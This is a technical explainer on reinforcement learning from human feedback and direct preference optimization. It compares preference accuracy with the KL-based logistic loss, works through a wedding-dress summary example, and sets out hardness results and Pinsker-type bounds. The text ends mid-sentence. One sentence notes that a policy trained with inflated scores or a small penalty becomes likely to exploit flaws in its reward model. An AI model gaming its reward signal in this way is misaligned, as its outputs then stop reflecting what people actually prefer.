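# Preference Accuracy and the KL-Based Loss in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

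## How models learn from pairs of responses, and the two quantities compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a system on people's judgments of its behaviour. It is used where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring an objective from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Feedback can also be a correction, critique or rating, but for language models an annotator usually compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions at all, and reinforcement learning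 on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

Two numbers measure how well a model has learned from such pairs. The first, preference accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the model scores the annotator's preferred response higher. People usually report this number because it is easy to interpret. The second is the smooth loss that training minimises, which equals a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence up to a constant. The two measures can rank models differently.

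### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A reports doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, which covers more of the post but attributes to the writer a doubt she never states. Summary B reports only the fear of crying and giving offence, which is accurate but misses the gist. Four of the seven labelers who compared the summaries chose A. The researchers picked this case from ten disputed ones, so it is harder than a typical pair.

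The preference probability, written η, is the probability that an annotator drawn from the pool prefers the first response of a given pair. If four of seven annotators prefer A to B, the estimate of η is 4/7, or about 0.57. Most training sets do not allow this estimate because they hold only one vote per pair. The data then show only which response won, so a pair that would split seven annotators 4–3 looks the same as one on which they would all agree.

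To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Lambert notes that in most of the popular datasets for direct preference training, a strong language model now chooses the preferred response. η then describes that model's choices.

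The next step is to fit a reward model to these records. Engineers take a language model and swap its final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, for one that outputs a single number. That number is the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a pair, the score difference is

$$\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

and its sign is the model's ranking. The logistic function turns the difference into a probability:

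$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

A difference of 0 becomes 0.5, a difference of 1 becomes 0.73, and a difference of 3 becomes 0.95. A negative difference becomes 1 minus the value for the positive difference of the same size, so −1 becomes 0.27.

Behind this choice stands the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about the annotators. It holds that each response has one true score $r^*$, and that

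$$\eta = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

Solving for the difference between the two scores gives $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, the log-odds of the preference. For the wedding post, this is $\ln(4/3)$, about 0.29. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. This let Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores after training so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Real preferences need not obey the Bradley-Terry model, which fails whenever no single list of scores reproduces all the pairwise probabilities.

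Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the logistic loss, the average over recorded pairs of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won the vote and $y_l$ the one that lost. Suppose the model scores A three points above B. If the record names A, the pair contributes 0.05 to the loss; if it names B, the pair contributes 3.05. A confident ranking is cheap when the vote agrees with it and expensive when the vote does not.

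Finally the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model under training, usually called the policy and written π, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the policy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β controls how large the penalty for moving is.

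### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. Dividing it by β and regrouping terms leaves a KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

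$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels in the score difference. What remains is

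$$\Delta = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same logistic loss, using this Δ as the input. The scores come from the policy itself, so a response scores high if the policy makes it more probable than the reference model does.

The exact solution also amplifies small majorities among annotators. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that under Bradley-Terry preferences, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between two responses by $\left(\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their final policies, the 4–3 split on the wedding post multiplies the odds of A against B by $(4/3)^{20}$,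 or about 315. A real training run may not reach the ideal policy, but because of this amplification, whether η is above or below one half can greatly affect what the policy writes, even when annotators are almost evenly split.

### Preference accuracy and its variants

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define preference accuracy over the whole population of pairs as the average of

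$$\eta\,\mathbf{1}\{\Delta>0\} + (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{1}\{\Delta<0\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{\Delta=0\},$$

where each indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if its condition holds and zero if not. A tie earns half credit. (Chen and colleagues count ties as correct, which rarely matters because exact ties are rare.) The size of Δ plays no part. On the wedding post, a model that puts A ahead by a hair earns the same 4/7 as one that puts A ahead by a mile.

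That 4/7 is the model's agreement with one annotator's label. The same model would score 100% on this pair if it were compared with the majority label instead. Siding with the majority on every pair maximises both measures. This gives 100% accuracy against majority labels, but accuracy against single votes only reaches the average of the larger of η and 1 − η, which is below 100% wherever annotators disagree.

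Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data. If annotators are independent draws from one pool, two of them agree on a pair with probability $\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the share of the pool that prefers a given response. With average agreement of 72%, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy against single votes is between 72%, if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 83%, if every pair splits about 83 to 17. A reward model that scored 72% might therefore have nothing left to learn about rankings, or it might be eleven points below the ceiling. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

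Collecting more votes per pair would help. In the same study, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, though the team usually bought one label per pair to cover more pairs. Chen and colleagues note that most public datasets either use a single rater or release only the aggregated result. So η is usually unknown, and an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of label it was scored against.

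For DPO, "accuracy" can also mean two different things. Relative accuracy, which depends on the sign of Δ, is the share of pairs on which training raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference model. Outright accuracy is the share of pairs on which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues call these "reward accuracy" and "ranking accuracy".

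In this example, annotators prefer response A to response B, but the reference model is four times as likely to produce B. The probabilities below are invented and far larger than those of real responses, which are many words long.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | A compared with reference | B compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.010 | 0.040 | | |
| Policy 1 | 0.020 | 0.030 | × 2 | × 0.75 |
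| Policy 2 | 0.008 | 0.016 | × 0.8 | × 0.4 |

Policy 1 has doubled the probability of A and cut that of B by a quarter. With β at 0.1, its score difference is $0.1 \times \ln(2/0.75)$, or about 0.10 in favour of A, so the pair counts as correct under relative accuracy. It counts as wrong under outright accuracy because the policy still produces B more often than A. Policy 2 also gets the pair right under relative accuracy, with a score difference of 0.07, even though both responses have become less likely than they were before training. Lambert calls this preference displacement and describes it as common in DPO. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator compared.

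Chen and colleagues reasonably consider outright accuracy more important in practice than relative accuracy, since users receive text sampled from the policy and not from its ratio to a reference model. But response length distorts outright accuracy. The probability of a response is a product over its words, so longer responses tend to be less probable regardless of quality, and annotators often prefer longer responses. Dividing by length corrects the comparison, but it is unclear how one would sample text from the adjusted probabilities. Relative accuracy largely avoids the problem because the reference model's probability also shrinks with length. Its Δ also appears in the DPO loss, which makes it the direct counterpart of a reward model's accuracy. Wills and colleagues, who build their theory on relative accuracy, caution that it does not by itself establish that the generated responses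 have improved.

### Two uses of Kullback-Leibler divergence

A KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For two coins, the true one landing heads with probability $p$ and the model of it with probability $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The value is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. An annotator's choice between two responses is such a coin flip, with η as the true probability and σ(Δ) as the model's. Suppose that η for the wedding post is exactly 4/7 and that a reward model gives A a probability of 0.8. Then

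$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac47\ln\frac{4/7}{0.8} + \tfrac37\ln\frac{3/7}{0.2} \approx -0.192 + 0.327 \approx 0.134.$$

The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions changes it to 0.117, so their order matters. The KL-based loss puts the true probability first and averages the divergence over pairs. The logistic loss equals this average plus a constant that depends only on the annotators' disagreement.

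A second reward model gives A a probability of 3/7. It ranks the pair in the wrong order, but its divergence is only 0.041, less than a third of the first model's. On this pair, the overconfident first model has the higher accuracy, while the second, which is only mildly wrong, has the lower KL-based loss.

The loss on preference pairs measures the KL divergence between the annotators and the model that predicts them, over two outcomes, A wins or B wins. The policy penalty in RLHF is also a KL divergence, but it compares the policy with the reference model over all the responses the policy could write. Ouyang and colleagues put the two in separate equations, for separate stages of training. The magnitudes also differ. A reward model that scores all responses equally is never more than 0.69 nats from the annotators, whereas the final policies of Stiennon and colleagues were 14 and 18 nats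 from the model they started from.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy.

The two uses are easier to confuse in DPO because it has only one training objective, with no separate term for the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, which enters through the score. β now scales Δ, and Lambert writes that it therefore sets how far the policy moves. This is true of the ideal solution when annotators disagree at least a little. If all of them would choose A, the formula of Chen and colleagues makes the ideal ratio of A to B infinite at any β, and in a dataset with one vote per pair,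 every pair looks unanimous.

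## Why training minimises the KL-based loss instead of counting errors

The researchers who established RLHF trained their reward models on the logistic loss, even where they reported accuracy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted reward models to people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and judged the method by how well the trained agents performed. Stiennon and colleagues applied the same loss to summaries. After training on Reddit posts alone, their reward models agreed with labelers about news summaries 62.4% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 66.5% at 6.7 billion, while the labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4% accuracy in predicting the preferences of labelers who had supplied the training data, and 69.6% for held-out labelers.

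Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe minimising the KL-based loss as maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded votes most probable. The negative logarithm of that probability is the logistic loss. This gives the loss a statistical justification, but it doesn't explain why training doesn't use accuracy directly.

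### Accuracy gives gradient descent nothing to follow

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. If a reward model scores the winning response 0.8 points below the losing one, a small change to the parameters might reduce the gap to 0.79. The ranking would still be wrong, so the pair would still count as an error, and the derivative of accuracy is zero. It is zero at every Δ except 0, where accuracy jumps and has no derivative. Gradient descent on accuracy would therefore leave the model where it started. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) gives this discontinuity as the reason researchers often replace the error count with a surrogate, a loss that is easier to optimise than the quantity they care about.

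One could try to search for the most accurate model without using gradients. Even for very simple models, though, no efficient search works in general. Take a linear scorer, which computes $r(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$ from a list $\phi$ of $d$ numerical features of the response and a list $\theta$ of weights. Zhu and colleagues use this model for their theory and note that the features usually come from a pretrained language model without its last layer. For each recorded pair, let

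$$v = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l).$$

Then $\Delta = \theta\cdot v$, and the scorer ranks the pair correctly when $\theta\cdot v > 0$. Each pair corresponds to a vector $v$ in $d$-dimensional space. The weights $\theta$ define one half of that space, and the correctly ranked pairs are those whose vectors lie in it. Maximising accuracy means choosing $\theta$ so that this half contains as many of the vectors as possible.

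In *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978), Johnson and Preparata studied this geometric problem using arrows that represented voters' preferences on $d$ political issues. The fullest hemisphere marked a position that a majority would probably support. They proved that the problem is NP-complete when the number of dimensions is not fixed in advance. An algorithm that always solved it quickly could therefore be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. One problem in that family is to set variables to true or false so that as many two-part "or" conditions as possible are satisfied. Their proof shows how to translate any instance of that problem into a set of arrows whose fullest hemisphere gives the answer.

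For a fixed number of dimensions $d$, Johnson and Preparata's algorithm takes on the order of $n^{d-1}\log n$ operations for $n$ arrows. For 10,000 pairs and 4 features this is roughly $10^{13}$, which a modern computer can manage. For 1,000 features it is about $10^{4000}$. The problem is also much easier if some scorer ranks every pair correctly, because finding that scorer is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. The hard cases are datasets that no scorer fits perfectly, including any dataset in which two annotators disagree on the same pair.

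Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem much easier. Getting half the pairs right is trivial because, ties aside, reversing the sign of a scorer's weights turns fewer than half right into more than half. But *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a linear rule that is right on even 51% of labelled examples is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the problems in that family, even when a rule of the form "all of these features are present" is right on 99% of them. The result carries over to preference pairs because any labelled example can be rewritten as an arrow. Kann (2000) also lists a result that no efficient algorithm can guarantee keeping the number of errors within a fixed multiple of the minimum, unless all the problems in the family turn out to be easy.

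These proofs concern the worst case, and real preference data are not chosen to make an algorithm fail. The proofs also restrict the kind of model the algorithm may return. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the hardness from linear rules to polynomials of any fixed degree. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), however, no NP-hardness result is known for algorithms that may return any predictor, although several results point to hardness under cryptographic assumptions. So the proofs rule out a general method for maximising the accuracy of linear scorers, but they don't show that a large neural network can't achieve high accuracy on ordinary data.

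The logistic loss avoids the computational problem for linear scorers because it is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Zhu and colleagues show that if annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, the estimated weights approach the true ones with an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. That assumption rules out the datasets used in the hardness proofs. Without it, the minimiser of the logistic loss need not be the most accurate linear scorer. If it always were, minimising the logistic loss, which is easy, would solve Johnson and Preparata's hard problem. For a neural network, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters, but it still has a usable gradient.

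### Splitting the loss into disagreement and model error

Consider one pair with preference probability η, and write $q = \sigma(\Delta)$ for the model's probability that the first response wins. An annotator chooses the first response with probability η, and the loss is then $-\ln q$. With probability $1-\eta$ the annotator chooses the second, and the loss is $-\ln(1-q)$, because $\sigma(-\Delta) = 1-\sigma(\Delta)$. The expected loss is

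$$\ell = -\eta\ln q - (1-\eta)\ln(1-q).$$

To bring out the KL divergence, rewrite each logarithm so that it contains the true probability:

$$-\ln q = -\ln\eta + \ln\frac{\eta}{q}, \qquad -\ln(1-q) = -\ln(1-\eta) + \ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-q}.$$

Substituting these and collecting terms gives

$$\ell = \underbrace{-\eta\ln\eta-(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)}_{H(\eta)} + \underbrace{\eta\ln\frac{\eta}{q}+(1-\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-q}}_{\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta))}.$$

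$H(\eta)$ is the entropy of the vote, which measures how unpredictable it is. It is zero when annotators are unanimous and reaches its maximum, 0.693, when they are evenly split. The model's prediction affects only the KL term. For the wedding post, where η is 4/7, the entropy is 0.683. The overconfident model, which gives A a probability of 0.8, has an expected loss of 0.683 + 0.134 = 0.817. The model that gives A a probability of 3/7, and so ranks the pair the wrong way round, has an expected loss of 0.683 + 0.041 = 0.724.

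The split still holds after averaging over pairs, and the average entropy does not depend on the model. Minimising the logistic loss is therefore the same as minimising the KL-based loss (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*). This is useful because computing the KL-based loss directly requires knowing η, while the logistic loss can be computed from the votes alone. The average logistic loss over many pairs approaches the expected value above.

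However, a logistic loss is hard to interpret by itself, because the lowest value any model could reach is the average entropy of the annotators' choices. If annotators are again independent draws from one pool, the 72% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' labelers puts that entropy between 0.39 and 0.45 nats, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. A reward model with a loss of 0.50 on fresh pairs would then be between 0.05 and 0.11 nats above the minimum. This excess loss measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the annotators'.

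If a single recorded vote is treated as certain, its entropy is zero, so the logistic loss equals the KL divergence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the two are equal for yes-or-no labels and differ by an entropy constant when the label is a share of several votes. However, the divergence here is from the recorded vote, not from the distribution of votes in the annotator pool. A model that memorises its training pairs can push its loss on them towards zero, well below the 0.39 minimum that disagreement would impose on fresh pairs, by becoming certain about votes that could have gone the other way. Lambert reports that engineers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data to avoid this kind of overfitting.

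### How single votes add up to a probability

The derivative of the loss on an observed pair, with Δ measured as the winner's score minus the loser's, is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\ln\sigma(\Delta)\big] = -(1-\sigma(\Delta)).$$

The derivative is negative, so gradient descent increases Δ. The size of the derivative is the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen.

| Δ | Probability given to the recorded winner | Accuracy credit | Logistic loss | Size of gradient |
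|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | ½ | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model gets wrong by two points has about seven times the influence of a pair it gets right by two points, and about 130 times that of a pair it gets right by five. Training therefore focuses mostly on confident mistakes. The gradient on pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin is small but never zero, so training continues to widen the gap between two responses long after their order is correct.

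On a contested pair the votes push in opposite directions. Each vote for A raises Δ with a force of $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and each vote for B lowers it with a force of $\sigma(\Delta)$. The forces balance when

$$\eta\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = (1-\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta),$$

which simplifies to $\sigma(\Delta) = \eta$, or

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

This is the only minimum, because the second derivative, $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, is always positive. If annotators are unanimous, there is no finite minimum, and the loss keeps falling as Δ grows. Otherwise, the best Δ is positive when η is above one half and negative when η is below it. It therefore ranks the response most annotators prefer higher, which also maximises accuracy. When annotators split evenly, the best Δ is zero, and every ranking is equally accurate.

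A model that minimises the loss on every pair therefore also reaches the highest possible accuracy, and inequalities limit how much accuracy a model can lose if it comes close to the minimum. This assumes that the model can set Δ separately for each pair. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012) note in *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* that researchers turned to convex surrogates because minimising the number of errors is intractable. They also show that surrogates that work for yes-or-no classification can fail when a single list of scores has to rank many items.

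The logarithm is essential to this balance. Lambert warns that maximising the average probability that the model gives to recorded winners, which looks like a smoothed version of accuracy, is a different objective from maximising the average log-probability. On a pair with η above one half, the average probability keeps rising as Δ grows, so the ideal model would be certain that A wins even on a 4–3 split. Confident mistakes would also barely affect training, because the size of the gradient is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is 0.10 at both Δ = −2 and Δ = 2, and 0.007 at Δ = −5.

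Giving little weight to votes that strongly contradict the model's scores is sometimes an advantage, because the votes may be wrong. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, the logistic loss gives that vote close to the maximum influence. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the model's probability from $\sigma(\Delta)$ to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.05$. At Δ = −5, this reduces the size of the gradient from 0.99 to 0.11. The model still learns from ordinary errors but largely ignores votes that contradict a very large score difference.

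### Calibration and the scale of the scores

To minimise the loss, a model must rank responses correctly and give calibrated probabilities. Among pairs where it gives the first response an 80% chance, annotators should choose that response about 80% of the time. Multiplying every score of a calibrated model by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the probabilities too extreme. For the wedding post, the ideal score difference of 0.29 would become 2.9. The model would still rank A first, but its expected loss would rise from 0.68 to 1.29, well above the 0.69 of a model that scores both responses equally.

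Calibration therefore fixes the scale of the scores. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons cover all pairs, the loss is lowest when $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to the strength of the annotators' preference for each response. This determines the scores up to an added constant. They tested this on an artificial problem in which the "responses" were numbers between −10 and 10, and a two-peaked curve described how much a simulated annotator liked each one. A small neural network, trained only on which number won each of 32,768 random comparisons, closely reproduced the curve, including the relative heights of the peaks. It could recover the heights because the simulated annotator was inconsistent, choosing the number it liked more with greater frequency when the difference in preference was larger. If the annotator had always chosen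 the number it liked more, the comparisons would have shown only how it ranked the numbers, not how strongly it preferred one to another.

The distances between scores matter when reinforcement learning uses them with a fixed penalty β. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of a response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. For the wedding post with β at 0.05, doubling the scores leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the factor multiplying the odds of A against B from about 315 to about 99,000. Inflated scores therefore cause the same problems that Lai and colleagues describe when β is too small: the policy concentrates on high-scoring responses and moves far from the reference model, its output becomes less varied, and it becomes more likely to exploit flaws in the reward model.

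One objection to the KL-based loss is that many uses of a reward model need only the order of its scores. In best-of-N sampling, which Lambert describes, a language model writes several responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves that choice unchanged. Zhu and colleagues likewise evaluate a reward model by the response it ranks highest for each prompt. If only the order matters, calibration is unnecessary, and training a limited model to get its probabilities right might make some of its rankings wrong. Sun and Shen base an alternative training objective on the idea that only the order has to be right.

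The objection is sound for best-of-N sampling. It also partly holds in reinforcement learning, because engineers choose β by experiment and can correct for scores that are all too large by the same factor. But adjusting β cannot correct uneven distortion. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have true scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the ideal policy produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.1 and 2 ranks every pair correctly, but the policy then produces the middle response only 12% of the time, barely more often than the worst one. No value of β restores the original proportions. Distortion between prompts causes a similar problem, since the policy moves furthest from the reference model on the prompts where the scores are most spread out.

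Even when only the order of responses matters, a low loss on the recorded pairs may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated score falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons one collects. This happens because responses that appear in few comparisons have poorly estimated scores, which can come out too high. Measuring accuracy on the same data would not reveal the problem, because those responses contribute little to the accuracy, just as they contribute little to the loss. Zhu and colleagues lower the scores of poorly covered responses before choosing, so that the error again shrinks as the data grow.

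## What a low loss guarantees when the model is unrestricted

A model that minimises the loss on every pair also ranks every pair as well as possible, but training never quite reaches the minimum. In the early 2000s, statisticians worked out how much accuracy a yes-or-no classifier can lose when its loss is close to the minimum. Their answer also applies to preference data, because predicting which of two responses an annotator will choose is a yes-or-no problem.

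*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) distinguishes three reasons why a trained model can fall short. It may have been trained on too few examples, the class of models it was chosen from may not contain the best one, or minimising the surrogate loss may not minimise classification error. To isolate the effect of the surrogate, the paper measures both the loss and the error over the whole population and lets the model be any function. For preferences, this means a model that can choose Δ freely for each pair. Even a perfect reward model has less freedom, because if it scores A two points above B and B one point above C, it must score A three points above C.

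The inequalities below also hold for restricted models, provided the excess loss is still measured from the lowest value that any function could reach. A restricted model may be unable to get close to that value. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that the guarantee can fail for neural networks if the excess loss is instead measured from the best model of the same class.

To illustrate all the inequalities, suppose that on every pair 75% of annotators prefer one response to the other, and that the model's expected loss is 0.60.

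### A wrong ranking costs at least ln 2

With Δ measured as the winner's score minus the loser's, the loss on a recorded vote is $\ln(1+e^{-\Delta})$. It falls as Δ grows and equals ln 2, about 0.693, at Δ = 0. A pair that the model ranks against the recorded vote therefore contributes at least ln 2 to the total. A tie contributes exactly ln 2 and counts as half an error, and no pair contributes less than zero. Averaging over pairs gives

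$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\text{logistic loss}}{\ln 2},$$

where the error rate is 1 minus the accuracy.

This bound needs no assumptions about the annotators or the model. It holds for both training votes and new ones, as long as the loss and the accuracy are measured on the same votes. If the average training loss is 0.10, the model ranks at most 14% of the training votes wrongly.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, prove a looser version with a factor of 2 in place of 1/ln 2, which is about 1.44. PRISM is a method for choosing fine-tuning data that moves a language model towards some target behaviour. Each target example pairs a wanted response with an unwanted one. Let $x$ be the probability that the model gives to the wanted response when only those two are possible. If $x$ is at least ½, then $2x$ is at least 1, so the share of pairs on which the model favours the wanted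 response is at most twice the average of $x$. Also, $x$ is never more than $-\ln(1-x)$, the KL divergence from a chooser that always picks the unwanted response. Together, these two bounds give the factor of 2. The result is loose because the bounds are both exact only in the limit at $x = 0$. Comparing the divergence directly with its value at $x = ½$, which is $\ln 2$, gives the tighter factor of 1/ln 2.

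PRISM also uses the inequality in the opposite direction from preference training. It aims to increase the divergence, because a model far from the always-unwanted chooser favours the wanted responses. The bound then limits how many pairs the model can rank in the wanted order. A larger divergence does not guarantee more such pairs, since a model could raise the average divergence by becoming extremely confident about a few of them.

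In the running example, 0.60 divided by ln 2 is 0.87, so the bound allows an error rate as high as 87%. This is useless, since tossing a coin gives 50%. The bound is so loose because it doesn't separate the loss due to annotators' disagreement from the loss due to the model's errors. A model with the ideal Δ on every pair would still have a loss of 0.562, for which the bound allows an 81% error rate, although its actual error rate would be 25%.

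The ln 2 bound is also weak for real annotators. For the labelers of Stiennon and colleagues, the lowest possible loss on new votes is between 0.39 and 0.45. Even for a perfect model of those labelers, the bound cannot rule out an error rate of 56%. It is informative when annotators are nearly unanimous, or when we only want to know how well a model fits the votes it was trained on.

### Measuring from the lowest possible loss

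The remedy is to compare the model's accuracy and loss with those of the best possible model. The best possible accuracy is the average of max(η, 1 − η), which a model reaches by ranking every pair as the majority does. Ranking a pair the other way gives an accuracy of min(η, 1 − η) on that pair, which is lower by |2η − 1|. This difference is 0.5 on a 75–25 split and 1/7 on the 4–3 split of the wedding post. A tie in the model's ranking lowers accuracy by half as much. The accuracy shortfall is the average of these reductions over all pairs, counting zero for each pair on which the model agrees with the majority.

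To connect the shortfall to the loss, write $q = \sigma(\Delta)$ for the model's probability that the first response wins. If the model sides with the minority, $q$ and η lie on opposite sides of ½. The distance between them is then at least the distance from η to ½, so

$$|2\eta - 1| \le 2\,|\eta - q|.$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this distance into a KL divergence:

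$$\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q) \ge 2(\eta-q)^2.$$

For two outcomes the proof is short. Hold η fixed and let $g(q)$ be the left side minus the right side. Its derivative is

$$g'(q) = (q-\eta)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4\right).$$

Since $q(1-q)$ is at most ¼, the bracket is never negative. So $g$ falls until $q$ reaches $\eta$ and rises afterwards, and its minimum is $g(\eta) = 0$.

Together, the two inequalities show that a model loses at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q)}$ of accuracy on any pair. What remains is to average over pairs. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. And the average divergence is exactly the excess loss. Therefore

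$$\text{accuracy shortfall} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}.$$

In the running example, the lowest possible loss is 0.562, so the excess is 0.038 and the shortfall is at most 0.274. The best possible accuracy is 75%, so accuracy is guaranteed to be at least about 47.5%, which is far better than 13% but slightly worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Wills and colleagues state this inequality for DPO as a known property of the logistic loss, crediting Bartlett and colleagues and an earlier paper by Tong Zhang. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) showed that, under a mild condition on the loss, a small excess loss implies a small excess in classification errors. Zhang's general formula gives the same constant, √2, for the logistic loss. For DPO, the guarantee covers only relative accuracy, so a policy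 with almost no excess loss may still write the worse response more often than the better one.

Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed limit on the accuracy shortfall requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. To guarantee accuracy within five percentage points of the best possible, the excess must be at most 0.00125 nats. For one percentage point, it must be at most 0.00005 nats. Few reward models could be shown to have an excess that small, even if the lowest possible loss were known exactly.

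### The exact cost of siding with the minority

Pinsker's inequality gives a slightly loose lower bound on the excess loss from ranking a pair against the majority, but the exact bound can be calculated. On a 75–25 split, the expected loss is lowest at Δ = ln 3, about 1.10, and rises steadily as Δ moves away in either direction. Every negative Δ therefore gives a higher loss than Δ = 0, where the loss is ln 2 however the annotators vote. So the excess loss on a wrongly ranked pair is at least ln 2 minus the entropy of the vote. For this split, the bound is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131.

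In terms of θ = |2η − 1|, the accuracy lost on the pair, this minimum cost is

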